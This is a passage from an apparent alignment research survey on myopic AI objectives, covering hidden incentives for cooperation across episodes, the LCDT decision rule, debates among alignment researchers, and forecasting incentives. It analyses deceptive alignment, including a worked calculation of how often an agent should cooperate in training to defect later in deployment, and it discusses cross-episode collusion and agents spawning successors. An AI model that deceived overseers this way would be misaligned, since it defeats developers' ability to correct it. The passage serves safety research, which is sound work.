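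The same commenter argued that it isn't enough for an agent to be confident about who it is, since it could be confident that it is in a simulation. Developers would have to give it a much more specific belief, such as that humans built it and that no other intelligence arranged those humans. The commenter doubted that anyone can shape a system's beliefs so precisely, and expected this to be about as hard as giving the system good goals. That seems a fair objection to the general proposal, though an agent uncertain only about the episode number might just need a counter it trusts.

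It may also be hard to choose which decision theory a trained agent follows. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that maximise a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected value of each action. The agent uses a decision theory to choose actions, and the overseer uses one to calculate their expected value. Oesterheld shows that the agent's theory describes its behaviour in some situations and the overseer's does in others.

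### A laboratory version

Researchers had built an experimental counterpart to the button before the post appeared. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Shane Legg and Jan Leike presented an early version of the work at a 2019 workshop, under the title *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike gave a fuller account in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They were concerned that a learning algorithm can improve its score by changing its future inputs. A news recommender, for example, could predict clicks more accurately by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They called an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner wouldn't learn to act on it.

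Their test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects averages −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. As with the button, a myopic agent should take the immediate gain. The experimenters set the discount factor to 0 and counted an agent as failing if it mostly cooperated.

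Each agent's policy was a single adjustable number that set its chance of defecting, and the agent couldn't observe its last move. The basic learning method was REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely when a good reward follows it. Trained this way, the agents learned to defect almost without exception.

The experimenters then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best-performing 20 per cent and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The reward and the discount factor stayed the same. Across populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. Agents in the large populations often failed the test.

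This may happen because selection between learners depends on rewards over a longer period than training within each learner does. Krueger and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. When they replaced the population with an outer layer of REINFORCE, cooperation appeared only if that layer added up rewards over more than one step.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when agents were selected after every step on that step's reward alone. Krueger and colleagues explain this by the correlation between an agent's present policy and its last move. An agent that has settled on defecting usually defected last time as well, so it gets a reward of −1/2, while one that has settled on cooperating gets 0. Selection therefore favors the cooperator, even though defecting gives either agent 1/2 more on that step than cooperating would.

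This matches the superrational argument, in which an agent that spares its successor probably had a predecessor that spared it. But an agent that is only a single number can't reason about its predecessors. Selection favoured the far-sighted policy even though no agent had a model of the future, so good evidence that an agent behaves far-sightedly doesn't always show that it thinks about the future.

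Q-learning produced a similar effect without a population. It keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With a discount factor of 0 and random choices on 10% of steps, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its moves mostly receives −1/2 for defecting after a defection and 0 for cooperating after a cooperation, so its estimates mix up the effect of the present move with that of the previous one. The cooperating agents' estimates both hovered around −0.07, and these agents still mostly cooperated after 50,000 steps.

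That result depended on the starting conditions. The experimenters gave each agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, and made the first round follow a cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the agents always learned to defect.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners through copies of the environment, so that one agent's cooperation benefited the next agent to arrive there. This "context swapping" reduced cooperation to close to the level of the plain learners, though with 10 learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The Q-learners also no longer cooperated most of the time.

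Context swapping worked less well in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed the readership faster. At equal accuracy, it changed the readership more than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 per cent. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. The readerships in the different copies of the simulation had already diverged, so a learner faced a different task each time it moved between them.

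Later work on the prisoner's-dilemma test has been limited. Hubinger published code that reproduces parts of it. Krueger has suggested fine-tuning language models on the same game, rewarding only the present step, and would treat failure as fairly strong evidence of a dangerous system. Evan Murphy and a co-author ran an initial experiment on fine-tuned language models. They expected these models to look beyond the next token because fine-tuning uses completions many tokens long.

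### What per-action training favours

These results don't imply that training usually produces agents that refrain. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argued that policy-gradient training, which includes REINFORCE, pushes reward-seeking models to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and refuse counterfactual muggings. Such training reinforces an action according to the reward that follows, so a model that gives up reward to benefit another episode becomes less likely to do so again. The commenter expected collusion mainly where developers select among whole policies, as in population-based training. The behavior of the plain learners in the 2020 experiments fits this argument well.

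*Non-myopia stories* agrees that training on short-term reward works against acausal trades, with two exceptions. Once training is over, nothing corrects a model that starts to make them. And training will reinforce a trade that leads a model to behave deceptively and so earn more reward. The commenter's argument also assumes that training includes similar situations, and the commenter still worried about models that are unsure whether they are in a simulation.

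How much behavior each reward covers also matters. Language models commonly get one reward at the end of an episode, so every action in the episode has the same incentive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) still treats collusion across episodes as a serious concern.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to an agent's policy, as when a predictor acts on what it expects the agent to do. It proves that methods that estimate the value of actions, such as Q-learning, can converge only to "ratifiable" policies in these environments. A policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses is the best one available given that the agent follows that policy. A ratifiable policy always exists, but in some cases these methods normally can't converge to one, so they never settle on a policy.

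In a prisoner's dilemma against a predictor that copies the agent's policy, always cooperating isn't ratifiable, because an agent expected to cooperate would gain by defecting. The Q-learners that cooperated don't contradict this, because they played against their own past moves instead of a predictor. They also hadn't clearly converged, since their value estimates for the two actions stayed almost equal.

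*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses the theorem to argue for evaluating whole policies instead of single actions. This could help an agent do well when others predict its behaviour. But it is a drawback for anyone who wants the button pressed, because "always press" yields −9 in every episode after the first, while "never press" yields 0.

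Developers may also select whole policies without meaning to. *Non-myopia stories* observes that tuning a training setup and keeping the versions that perform best is a weak form of the same outer loop. Picking the best of 32 models is only as much selection as five yes-or-no choices, and it is unclear whether that is enough to produce far-sighted behaviour. The risk is greater if developers compare the models' total reward over many connected episodes, because models that leave the button alone will then score higher.

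## A decision rule that ignores its effect on other agents

Developers could try to prevent long-term scheming by limiting how far ahead a system plans. Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, point out that nobody knows what limit would be long enough for the system to be useful but short enough to prevent deception. They instead propose an agent that can plan any distance ahead but chooses as though nothing it does could change what any other agent decides. It counts its own later selves as other agents.

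Deception works by influencing someone else's decision. For example, a system might behave well in training so that its developers will release it. If it treats their decision as already settled, it has nothing to gain by pretending.

### How the rule works

LCDT is short for "lonely" causal decision theory. Like an ordinary causal agent, an LCDT agent uses a model in which arrows run from causes to effects, but it removes some of the arrows before it chooses an action.

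In the earlier example, a predictor earns a point for correctly guessing whether an investor will take a small payment now (A) or a larger one later (B). Suppose the investor hears the guess before choosing. After hearing "B", the investor picks B 60 per cent of the time. After hearing "A", the investor picks A 90 per cent of the time. A predictor that is an ordinary causal agent announces "A" because that gives it a 0.9 chance of the point instead of 0.6, even though the announcement makes the investor more likely to take the smaller payment.

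An LCDT agent starts with the same model, including the arrow from its announcement to the investor's choice. It marks every point in the model, or node, at which some agent decides. It then follows each path from its own action to a marked node and cuts the last arrow, the one that enters the node. The investor's choice still needs a probability, so the agent fills the gap with a fixed prior about what it will itself announce. If the prior gives "B" 90 per cent, the investor picks B with probability

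0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55

The agent chooses only at this point. It announces B because B is slightly more likely and the announcement no longer seems to affect the investor.

The prior matters in this example because if it gave the two announcements even odds, the probability of B would be 0.35 and the agent would announce A. Shimi and Hubinger don't know how an agent should arrive at its prior. They show that the prior can affect the choice only when the agent's action affects some outcome through a causal path that contains no other agent, and another agent downstream of the action also affects that outcome. The predictor's score is such an outcome, since it depends on both the announcement and the investor's pick. In Shimi and Hubinger's tests, the prior makes no difference to what LCDT does.

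The cuts apply only when the agent makes a choice. While learning, the agent uses the full model, so it can discover that announcements sway investors and can represent an investor's ten-year plan in full detail. Shimi and Hubinger also tried a variant that cuts the arrows between all the agents in the model, but rejected it because it can't represent people who influence one another.

LCDT therefore closes off certain causal paths, as Demski's directionality does, without shortening the world-model horizon. It also sets no time limit on the agent's goals, so it isn't a myopic objective in the sense used here. One commenter thought "myopia" was a misleading name for an agent that still plans for the future, and one of LCDT's authors suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" instead.

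### Small tests of the rule

Shimi and Hubinger compare LCDT with causal decision theory on a set of small problems. The payoffs represent the agent's own objective, not the training reward.

| Problem | Behaviour the designers want | Causal decision theory | LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate a person once | Pick the person's likelier action | Does so | Does so |
| Imitate a person repeatedly, with a prize for failing early | Match the person every time | Fails early on purpose | Matches every time |
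| Win approval that software computes from the action | Take the approved action | Does so | Does so |
| Win approval from a person who sees the action | Take the approved action | Does so | Has no preference |
| Imitate a model that the agent could edit | Leave the model alone | Edits it to make the task easier | Sees no point in editing |
| Choose when to defect, in training or in deployment | Always defect | Sometimes cooperates | Always defects |

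In the simplest problem, a person takes one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it takes the same action as the person. The agent's action doesn't affect the person's, so the causal diagram has no arrow between them to cut, and both rules pick the more likely action.

In the repeated version, the agent can gain by failing on purpose. In every round but the last, it knows what the person will do and can match it. If it fails in all of those rounds, the person copies it in the last one, which guarantees a match. Otherwise the person picks at random. With five rounds, and a match worth 1 in each of the first four and 10 in the last, matching in the first four rounds leads to an average total of 4 + 5 = 9. Failing in all four leads to a total of 10, so a causal agent fails on purpose. An LCDT agent cuts the arrows from its early answers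 to the person's final choice, so it calculates no benefit from failing.

When the agent can rewrite its own algorithm before it acts, LCDT cuts the causal arrow from the rewriting to the agent's later decisions. Rewriting then seems to the agent to change nothing, and Shimi and Hubinger assume that an indifferent agent will do whatever requires the least effort, which is to leave its algorithm unchanged. The same indifference is a drawback when a person gives the approval. The agent may know exactly which action the person wants, but it has no reason to take that action because it expects the person's verdict to be the same whatever it does.

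### When to defect

The deception problem adapts a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. The agent passes through training nodes, where an overseer is watching, and then deployment nodes, where nobody is. It can't tell which node it has reached. Defecting ends the run and yields 1 in training or 4 in deployment. Cooperating takes the agent to the next node, except at the last node, where it yields 0.

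With one node of each sort, suppose the agent decides in advance to defect with probability q wherever it is. Its expected payoff is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × q × 4 = 5q − 4q²

This is highest when q is 5/8, which gives 1.5625. Always defecting gives 1, and always cooperating gives 0.

An agent that reconsiders partway through has no reason to change this plan. If it defects with probability 5/8, it reaches deployment in 3/8 of runs, so at any node it should think the odds are 8 to 3 that it is in training. Defecting is then worth (8 × 1 + 3 × 4)/11, or 20/11. Cooperating has value only if the agent is in training and then defects in deployment, so it is worth 8/11 × 5/8 × 4, also 20/11. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry make the general point that the driver weighs different things when planning and when acting, but that the two don't conflict.

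Shimi and Hubinger give the probability of defecting as 1/3, which they take from analyses of the driver, but that answer was calculated for different payoffs. In the original puzzle, described in LessWrong's *absent minded driver dilemma*, the driver gets 0 for leaving the road at the first intersection, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. If the driver leaves at each intersection with probability q, the expected payoff is 4q(1 − q) + (1 − q)², which is highest when q is 1/3. With the payoffs of the deception problem, defecting a third of the time earns only about 1.22.

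Under their payoffs, the probability of defecting at each node falls when deployment nodes far outnumber training nodes, because an agent with many chances ahead can wait. They allow that it might approach 1 instead. With one training node and ten deployment nodes, the best plan is to defect about 24 per cent of the time at each node. These corrections don't harm their argument, because a causal agent still cooperates some of the time in training in the hope of defecting later for a larger payoff.

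An LCDT agent removes the causal arrow from its action to the overseer, so its choice in training seems to make no difference. In deployment, it calculates that defecting gives a payoff of 4. Since it can't tell whether it is in training or deployment, it defects everywhere, and the overseer catches it at the first training node, where it gets a payoff of 1.

This is the result Shimi and Hubinger want. The agent's goals are no better than before, but its behavior reveals them while developers can still correct them. Hubinger explained in the comments that he wants an agent to defect in deployment if and only if it defects in training. Developers could then adjust the agent until it behaved well in training and trust that it wasn't pretending.

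### Simulating HCH

An agent that sees no point in talking to people needs a special kind of task. Shimi and Hubinger suggest having it imitate HCH, an idealised process in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of that person, who can consult further copies. With enough copies, HCH might give very well-considered answers, but running it directly would take far too many resources. The agent would instead work out what HCH would answer and give that answer.

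The agent is scored on how closely its answer matches HCH's. The answer's effect on the score doesn't pass through any person's decision, so LCDT cuts no causal link between them and the agent can use its full abilities. If the question is how a city should prepare for floods in 2080, the people in HCH will think about the next several decades. The agent has to follow their thinking to predict their answer, but it needs no preference of its own about the city.

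A causal agent that could edit its internal model of HCH might find it easier to score well by making the simulated people always give the same answer, which would be trivial to predict. LCDT removes this motive because the simulated people are also agents, and an LCDT agent assumes its decisions cannot affect other agents.

HCH might still give a deceptive answer, and an accurate imitator would repeat it. Shimi argued in the comments that the imitator would at least add no deception of its own and would have no reason to hide how its simulation worked. He was less sure than Hubinger that HCH itself would be honest.

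The post also predicts that an LCDT agent's model of HCH would be easier for people to understand than an ordinary network trained to act like HCH. Joe Collman, who raised many of the objections under the post, replied that the agent could be a thin wrapper around an opaque simulation. The agent can run the simulation without understanding what is inside. This reply is strong because nothing in the cutting rule makes a model readable.

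### What the agent can no longer do

Shimi and Hubinger admit that an LCDT agent can't even ask someone to open a door. They accept this limit because simulating HCH doesn't require such requests. Koen Holtman, who has designed agents that plan in deliberately altered models of the world, wrote that in ordinary reinforcement learning, an LCDT agent rewarded by a person would find every policy equally good and so wouldn't respond to reward. He thought LCDT could work well if the reward came from a sensor that the model didn't count as an agent, and that it would also weaken any motive to manipulate bystanders.

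But an agent that won't manipulate bystanders may still harm them. Collman pointed out that it would accept any amount of harm caused through other agents in exchange for a tiny gain made some other way. It might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its future self will produce the same output regardless. Hubinger replied that the agent would behave this way in training too, where developers would see it and could correct it. Collman accepted that the agent wouldn't be deceptive, but doubted that developers could find an agent that consistently did the right thing.

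How LCDT affects planning depends on the agent's prior over what its later self will do. Suppose it costs 1 to start building a factory, and the finished factory is worth 3 to the agent if a later self completes it. LCDT treats the later self's decision as fixed, so the agent starts building if its prior probability of completion is above one third. The whole plan can take years, as long as no step depends on influencing an agent.

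Steven Byrnes, another commenter, saw a dilemma in the agent's prior about its own future actions. If it expects to do nothing after this moment, it won't attempt anything that takes several steps, including thinking a problem through. If it expects to go on deciding much as it does now, it can think problems through, but it can also make long-term plans. LCDT's proponents replied that this was a fair concern about agents that solve problems directly, and again recommended using LCDT for simulation.

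### What counts as an agent

The rule ignores the system's effect only on decisions that its model labels as an agent's. If the model represents a person as a large collection of cells, none of them an agent, LCDT will cut no causal links to that person, and the system may deceive them freely. One commenter imagined such a system concluding that it can never influence an agent, but that it has found inputs to certain biological neural networks that produce results it likes.

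Shimi and Hubinger hope that capable models will learn the concept of an agent anyway. Language models, for example, have to reproduce much text about people and their intentions. Shimi and Hubinger also suggest teaching the system to copy the human habit of seeing intentions everywhere, so that it labels too many things as agents rather than too few. Holtman thinks that even imperfect labels would prevent some manipulation, but notes that learned models may put people, vases and conveyor belts together in one node.

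Correct labels may not be enough. Collman described an agent that predicts which of two buttons a person will press and secretly swaps the wires. LCDT allows this because the swap changes only what the person's decision does, not the decision itself. The author who replied counted this as open misbehaviour, because the agent has no reason to hide the swap. Collman agreed that the agent wouldn't try to hide it, but expected that developers would correct the swaps they noticed and be left with the ones they didn't.

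In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares gives a reason to expect such gaps. He argues that an AI deceives people because of a fact about the world, namely that deceiving them serves its aims, so deceptiveness isn't a simple property of the AI's thoughts. LCDT hides one set of such facts when the agent makes a decision, but the agent can still use any others that have the same effect.

### Contradictions in the cut model

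Cutting arrows can also leave the agent with inconsistent beliefs. In Collman's example, an agent can burn a person's kite. The person might steer the kite left, steer it right or make angry gestures, and the agent must assume that burning the kite won't change which of these the person does. So it can end up 99 per cent certain that the kite is gone and 80 per cent certain that the person is still flying it.

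Holtman compared the resulting picture to someone miming with an invisible kite. The model still scores every action, but the scores may be nonsense. Hubinger was willing to accept this because the contradiction appears only when the agent chooses and doesn't affect what it learns. Byrnes doubted that it would last, since an agent clever enough to build the model would notice the missing arrows. Hubinger answered that the agent knows about the missing arrows but gives them no weight, and that it will never see a reason to change this rule, because changing itself seems to have no effect.

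The contradictions are more troubling when they affect the simulation itself. An efficient simulation of HCH probably contains parts that behave like agents. If the LCDT agent adjusts its simulation, it will ignore any effect that passes through those parts and so misjudge what the adjustment does. Hubinger called this a real concern and said the agent would try to simulate HCH without creating agents inside itself, which might be safer but might also be impossible to do efficiently.

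Collman thought that LCDT did remove the motives it was meant to remove, but in November 2021 he still expected it to be too broken to do anything useful. This is a serious objection because Shimi and Hubinger recommend the rule only for simulation.

### Whether far-sighted work needs far-sighted goals

Collman was writing as part of a wider argument in the comments on Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), where "prosaic" means using current machine-learning methods. Hubinger's plan starts with a simple description of agents that can do everything people want from advanced AI but never deceive. Developers would then need ways to check whether a model fits the description and to keep it fitting as training continues. Hubinger offered LCDT as evidence that such agents are possible, and thought checking would be the hardest part.

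Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long been pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, thought that the description was the hard part and that the later steps took for granted that it could be done. His example was an AI that designs molecular machinery that has to work for hours or days. The AI must choose the design for its later effects. Building the AI from short-sighted components doesn't avoid this, because a computer can plan even though its transistors contain no model of the future.

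TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous commenter, read this as a kind of conservation law, under which an AI whose plans reliably have distant effects chosen in advance must have reasoned about distant effects. Yudkowsky endorsed this version, and Hubinger agreed with it. The researcher Alex Turner later supported it with the example of a trip to a shop. Someone who always reaches the shop, whichever of two roads is closed, must behave differently in the two cases. Likewise, a plan that works despite many obstacles requires reasoning that responds to each of them.

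Both sides accept that such an AI needs a long world-model horizon, but they disagree about what its objective has to be. Hubinger's agent cares only about its own next output, such as whether that output matches HCH's. It may think about distant consequences for as long as it needs to, but only to find the right output.

Yudkowsky asked what would stop this agent from seeking more computing power, which would help it simulate HCH. Hubinger replied that the agent's goal is about actions, not states of the world. He cited a proof by Turner that the usual incentives to gain resources disappear when a goal is defined over an agent's history of actions and observations. He added that such a goal isn't enough by itself, because the agent might still make superrational bargains or build other agents. He gave LCDT as an example of a decision rule that prevents both.

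John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, tried to identify where Yudkowsky and Hubinger disagreed. He took Yudkowsky to believe that any act big enough to end the danger from AI requires solving a far-sighted problem, and that a short-sighted system can't solve such problems. Hubinger accepted the first claim but rejected the second. Wentworth predicted Yudkowsky would reply that the far-sightedness had moved into HCH, which must then be either dangerous or too weak. Hubinger thought HCH was safe but probably too weak. He proposed stronger targets, such as finding the hypothesis that scores highest when HCH's rating of its plausibility is multiplied by how well it fits the data.

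Another commenter, dxu, pressed the point with an argument Yudkowsky might make: an imitator that copies its target fully also copies any deception, while one that copies too little to deceive has probably lost the planning ability that made the target useful. Hubinger replied that developers should pick a target that wouldn't deceive, and imitate it because running it directly is impractical. Most of the safety then has to come from the target, and LCDT only stops the imitator from adding dangerous motives of its own.

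Edouard Harris restated the plan with a trustworthy man called Bob, whose simulated brain gets a million subjective years to work on the problem. Yudkowsky objected because he expected that nobody would have a faithful copy of Bob until long after the world had ended, and that imperfect copies would kill everyone if developers used them for vast amounts of work. Hubinger agreed that this was a good argument against simply training a model to act like Bob. Such training would probably produce a model with some other goal that happened to make it behave like Bob.

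### Whether understanding leads to wanting

TekhneMakre gave the most direct argument that systems that model the long-term future tend to develop long-term goals. A system that can predict far-sighted people already has everything it needs to pursue such goals, and TekhneMakre thought it would acquire some "by strong default". Imitating a person takes a lot of planning, such as deciding what to think about and in what order. A system that plans this way is already close to scheming, so a small change during training might make it scheme.

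Hubinger answered, "Agree by default but not by necessity." He was describing an agent that could exist, and the rest of his plan was about how to get one. LCDT supports him only on the point that such an agent could exist. If someone specified the agent's model, labels and goal by hand, it could represent a plan lasting decades, and the plan would influence its choices only as something to predict. The example can't show how often training would produce such an agent, which is what TekhneMakre doubted.

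Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't end up with HCH's long-term goals. The system has to carry out HCH's long-term planning anyway, so sharing the goals might be easier to learn than the idea of imitating somebody who has them. This would be goal leakage, and Ngo's worry is more specific than TekhneMakre's because he identified which goals the system would adopt. Hubinger conceded that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a system with the wrong goal, and said that the later steps of his plan were meant to prevent this.

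Ngo didn't see why those steps would lead to a myopic agent more easily than to one that simply obeys people. Hubinger answered that developers already know how to build weak myopic systems, but nobody knows how to build even a weak system that truly aims to obey. He also thought LCDT shows that describing myopia need be no more complicated than describing what an agent is. But he thought that description was still too complex to expect training to settle on it, and that the eventual solution would probably not look much like LCDT.

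## A forecaster scored today on a question about 2100

An agent that imitates HCH on how a city should prepare for floods in 2080 works on a distant question for a score it gets now. Forecasting offers a simpler version of this. Suppose a forecaster has to announce the chance that people will have abandoned a certain coastal city by 2100. Although the question is about 2100, the forecaster's goals may not reach that far. That depends on when the score arrives and what evidence decides it, as three possible contracts show:

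| Contract | When the score arrives | Evidence that settles it | What the forecaster has to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel** | Today | The judgement of a group of experts | What the experts will think |
| **Price** | Tomorrow | The next forecast or market price | What other forecasters or traders will think tomorrow |
| **Outcome** | 2100 | Whether people have abandoned the city | What will happen to the city |

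A forecaster that wants only the panel's score has a myopic objective. Suppose it believes the probability is 70 per cent but knows that the panel will say 40. If it loses points for any difference between its forecast and the panel's, it will announce 40. It needs to think about 2100 only as carefully as the panel does. With a better panel, the forecaster benefits from a longer world-model horizon, but its objective horizon stays the same. The same applies when an overseer's approval serves as a training reward.

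The outcome contract rewards the forecaster for announcing its own best estimate, but it can't motivate a forecaster that places no value on anything after today. For a forecaster with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a score that arrives in 2100 keeps about 2 per cent of its value. Discounting shrinks the score for every possible announcement by the same factor, so the best announcement stays the same. But because this forecaster's reward depends on what happens by 2100, it could gain by making the city's fate easier to predict or by tampering with the record of what it announced.

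The price contract seems to avoid both problems, because the forecaster has a one-day objective and a chain of later forecasts connects that objective to the real outcome.

### Traders who hold for one day

Suppose a market sells a claim that pays 100 dollars in 2100 if people have abandoned the city, and no trader holds the claim for more than a day. Ignore interest and risk for now, and assume everyone has the same information. On the last day, a trader will pay whatever they expect the claim to pay out. A day earlier, a trader will pay what they expect the last day's price to be, and so on back through about 27,000 days to the present.

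The law of iterated expectations connects these days. It holds that what people expect today to believe tomorrow, on average, is what they believe today. If a report due tomorrow will move the price to either 80 or 40 dollars with equal probability, the claim is worth 60 today. For one trader and a payout θ,

E₁[ E₂[θ] ] = E₁[θ]

where E₁ is the expectation today and E₂ the expectation tomorrow. Applying this at every step removes all the days in between, so today's price equals today's expectation of the payout in 2100. The market can therefore price an event more than seventy years away, even though every trader has an objective horizon of one day.

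The chain has to end in a real payout. If the claim never paid anything, traders would accept any price today, whether 10, 50 or 90, as long as they expected the same price tomorrow.

The chain can also fail when traders have different information, as Allen, Morris and Shin (2006) showed in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*. The law of iterated expectations holds for each trader but generally not for their average opinion. The title refers to Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The reader whose picks are closest to the average wins, so each reader tries to guess what the others will guess.

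Suppose a claim pays one dollar in 2100 for every centimetre the sea has risen. Allen and colleagues assume that the final value is fixed before trading begins, though nobody knows it. Suppose it is 80, the published estimate is 40, and the traders' private estimates average 80. If the two kinds of estimate are equally reliable, each trader expects a value halfway between the published estimate and their own, so the average expectation is 60.

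Now suppose each trader has to guess that average. Everyone has seen the published 40, while private estimates differ, so the published figure is a better guide to other people's opinions than to the sea. The guesses average 50. If traders had to guess the average of those guesses, they would average 45. After k rounds, the weight remaining on the true value is

( β / (α + β) )ᵏ

where α is the precision of the public estimate and β that of the private ones. When the two are equal, the weight halves each round, and after ten rounds the average guess is 40.04.

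Traders who will sell tomorrow care about what others will think tomorrow, which pulls prices towards the published figure. In the full model, each generation of traders buys when young and sells to the next generation. Traders also learn from past prices, which weakens the pull but doesn't remove it. Before the final trading date, the price is on average further from the truth than the traders' own average estimate, and it approaches the truth only gradually. The gap between the price and that estimate disappears if traders are indifferent to risk or have perfect private information.

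Allen and colleagues compare this with a two-date market in which the same traders stay until the payout. When random buying and selling makes prices nearly uninformative, the average price in the sea-level example is 60 on both dates. With short-term traders, it is 50 on the first date and 60 on the second. The bias appears even if only some traders may need their money early. The effect may be small in practice, since simulations by other economists suggest that prices differ little between the two kinds of market.

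### When everyone informed knows the value

An asset can be mispriced even when well-informed traders know exactly what it is worth. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models two assets that pay the same fixed dividend forever. People can always exchange the first for 1 unit of goods. The second is in fixed supply, and its price would also be 1 if everyone judged it correctly. Some buyers are "noise traders", who misjudge its next price by a random amount.

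An informed investor who sees the asset selling for 0.9 would like to buy it. But they have to sell it to the next generation, whose noise traders may be even gloomier, and fear of that loss limits how much they buy. If the noise traders' errors average zero, the average price is

1 − 2γμ²σ² / ( r(1 + r)² )

where γ measures how much investors dislike risk, μ is the proportion of noise traders, σ² is the variance of their errors, and r is the dividend. With γ at 1, half the traders misjudging by a typical 0.1, and a dividend of 0.05, the average price is about 0.91, even though half the market knows that the asset's dividends justify a price of 1.

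Milton Friedman argued that traders with bad judgement would lose money and leave the market. De Long and colleagues find that noise traders who are too optimistic on average can earn higher returns than informed investors. Their mood swings make an asset risky, which lowers its price, and they hold more of it than informed investors do. Profits therefore don't reliably select the better forecasters. In an earlier version, *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders* (1987), they concluded that markets allocate capital less well the more short-term traders dominate them.

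A forecaster with a price contract has to model the market's mood tomorrow and may have little reason to study the city. Its goals stay short-term, but its announcements become less reliable as forecasts of 2100. A series of identical forecasters with the same data and no dislike of risk should avoid both problems, though any mistake in their shared model would go uncorrected until 2100.

### A present wish about the far future

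A goal someone has today can also be about 2100, with no panel or price in between. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes this kind of goal from concern only for the present. On the simplest version of the present-aim theory, people have most reason to do whatever best fulfils their present desires. Under "Egoism of the Present", they should instead care only about their own well-being at this moment.

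Parfit illustrates the difference with a person in agony. If they endure it for one more minute, it will end for good. If they press a button, it will stop at once but come back within a few minutes and last for fifty years. If well-being means pleasure and the absence of pain, Egoism of the Present implies that they should press the button, which Parfit calls absurd. Under the present-aim theory, the right choice depends on what they want now, and most people in agony also want to avoid fifty years of it, so they should not press the button.

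The myopic agent that presses the button in *Open Problems with Myopia* resembles the egoist of the present. An agent that now wants every later episode to go well doesn't press the button, even though its desire is also a present one.

Some people fall between these extremes, caring about the future but giving less weight to its more distant parts. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, imagines a man called Proximus who often puts off pains even though he knows this will make them worse. A discount factor between 0 and 1 describes a similar attitude, although Parfit thinks people's concern usually drops fastest over the near future.

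In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes someone who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This person would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Parfit considers this irrational because the twelve-month cutoff is arbitrary. The end of a training episode is similarly arbitrary, so a system that reflected on its goals might extend them beyond it. But Parfit's argument is about what people have reason to do, so it can't show what a trained system will do.

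### Goals that last only a moment

A desire about 2100 doesn't have to last until 2100. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden goes further and judges a person's rationality separately at each moment. On this view, what people ought to believe now depends on their present state of mind, not directly on what they believed before. They should treat information about their own past and future beliefs as they would information about anyone else's.

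Hedden describes Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Hedden explains this apparent failure to stay consistent over time by arguing that the same evidence requires the same beliefs, so two physicists with identical evidence would be just as wrong to disagree. Someone who believes what their evidence supports at each moment will therefore also be consistent over time.

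The paper covers belief and leaves preferences to other work, but the idea extends naturally to goals. If an agent wants the same thing for 2100 at every moment and remembers what it has done so far, it can keep building on its earlier work. It will then behave like a long-term planner, even if no rule binds it to its earlier plans.

Critics doubt that judging single moments is enough. A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of earning a degree, which takes a stable commitment to one field. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one requirement of rationality extends over time, the requirement to fill in the details of partial plans. These objections concern what makes a person rational, and a system could pursue a goal for decades without meeting either side's standard.

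An agent that now wants 2100 to go well therefore has an objective horizon that extends to 2100, and it poses the same risks as any other agent with a long-term goal. A desire that will last only a minute may be even more worrying, because an agent that expects to lose it has to act quickly. It could use that minute to build another system that will keep pursuing the goal.

The safety question is therefore which events would satisfy the forecaster's goal. A forecaster whose goal is the panel's score gets it today, whatever happens to the city. One whose goal is to announce what it currently believes can also succeed today. If the goal is for the announcement to match what happens in 2100, success is not settled until then. The last two forecasters would announce the same numbers as long as their announcements had no effect on the city.

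### When the forecast changes the event

Suppose that residents and investors read the forecast. A high chance of abandonment drives them away, and a low one reassures them. If the forecaster announces a chance of q, the true chance becomes

0.2 + 0.6q

This is a performative prediction, because publishing it changes the chance of the predicted event. Only an announcement of 0.5 is self-consistent, meaning that the event's chance after the announcement equals the number announced.

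The forecaster loses (1 − q)² points if people abandon the city and q² if they don't. This squared-error rule is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who can't affect the event does best by announcing its true belief. In this case, though, the expected loss is

0.2 + 0.2q(1 − q)

The self-consistent forecast, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25, the worst score of any forecast. Announcing 0 or 1 reduces the expected loss to 0.20, even though announcing 1 makes the true chance only 0.8.

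The reason becomes clear if the expected loss is split into two parts. With p as the true chance,

expected loss = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

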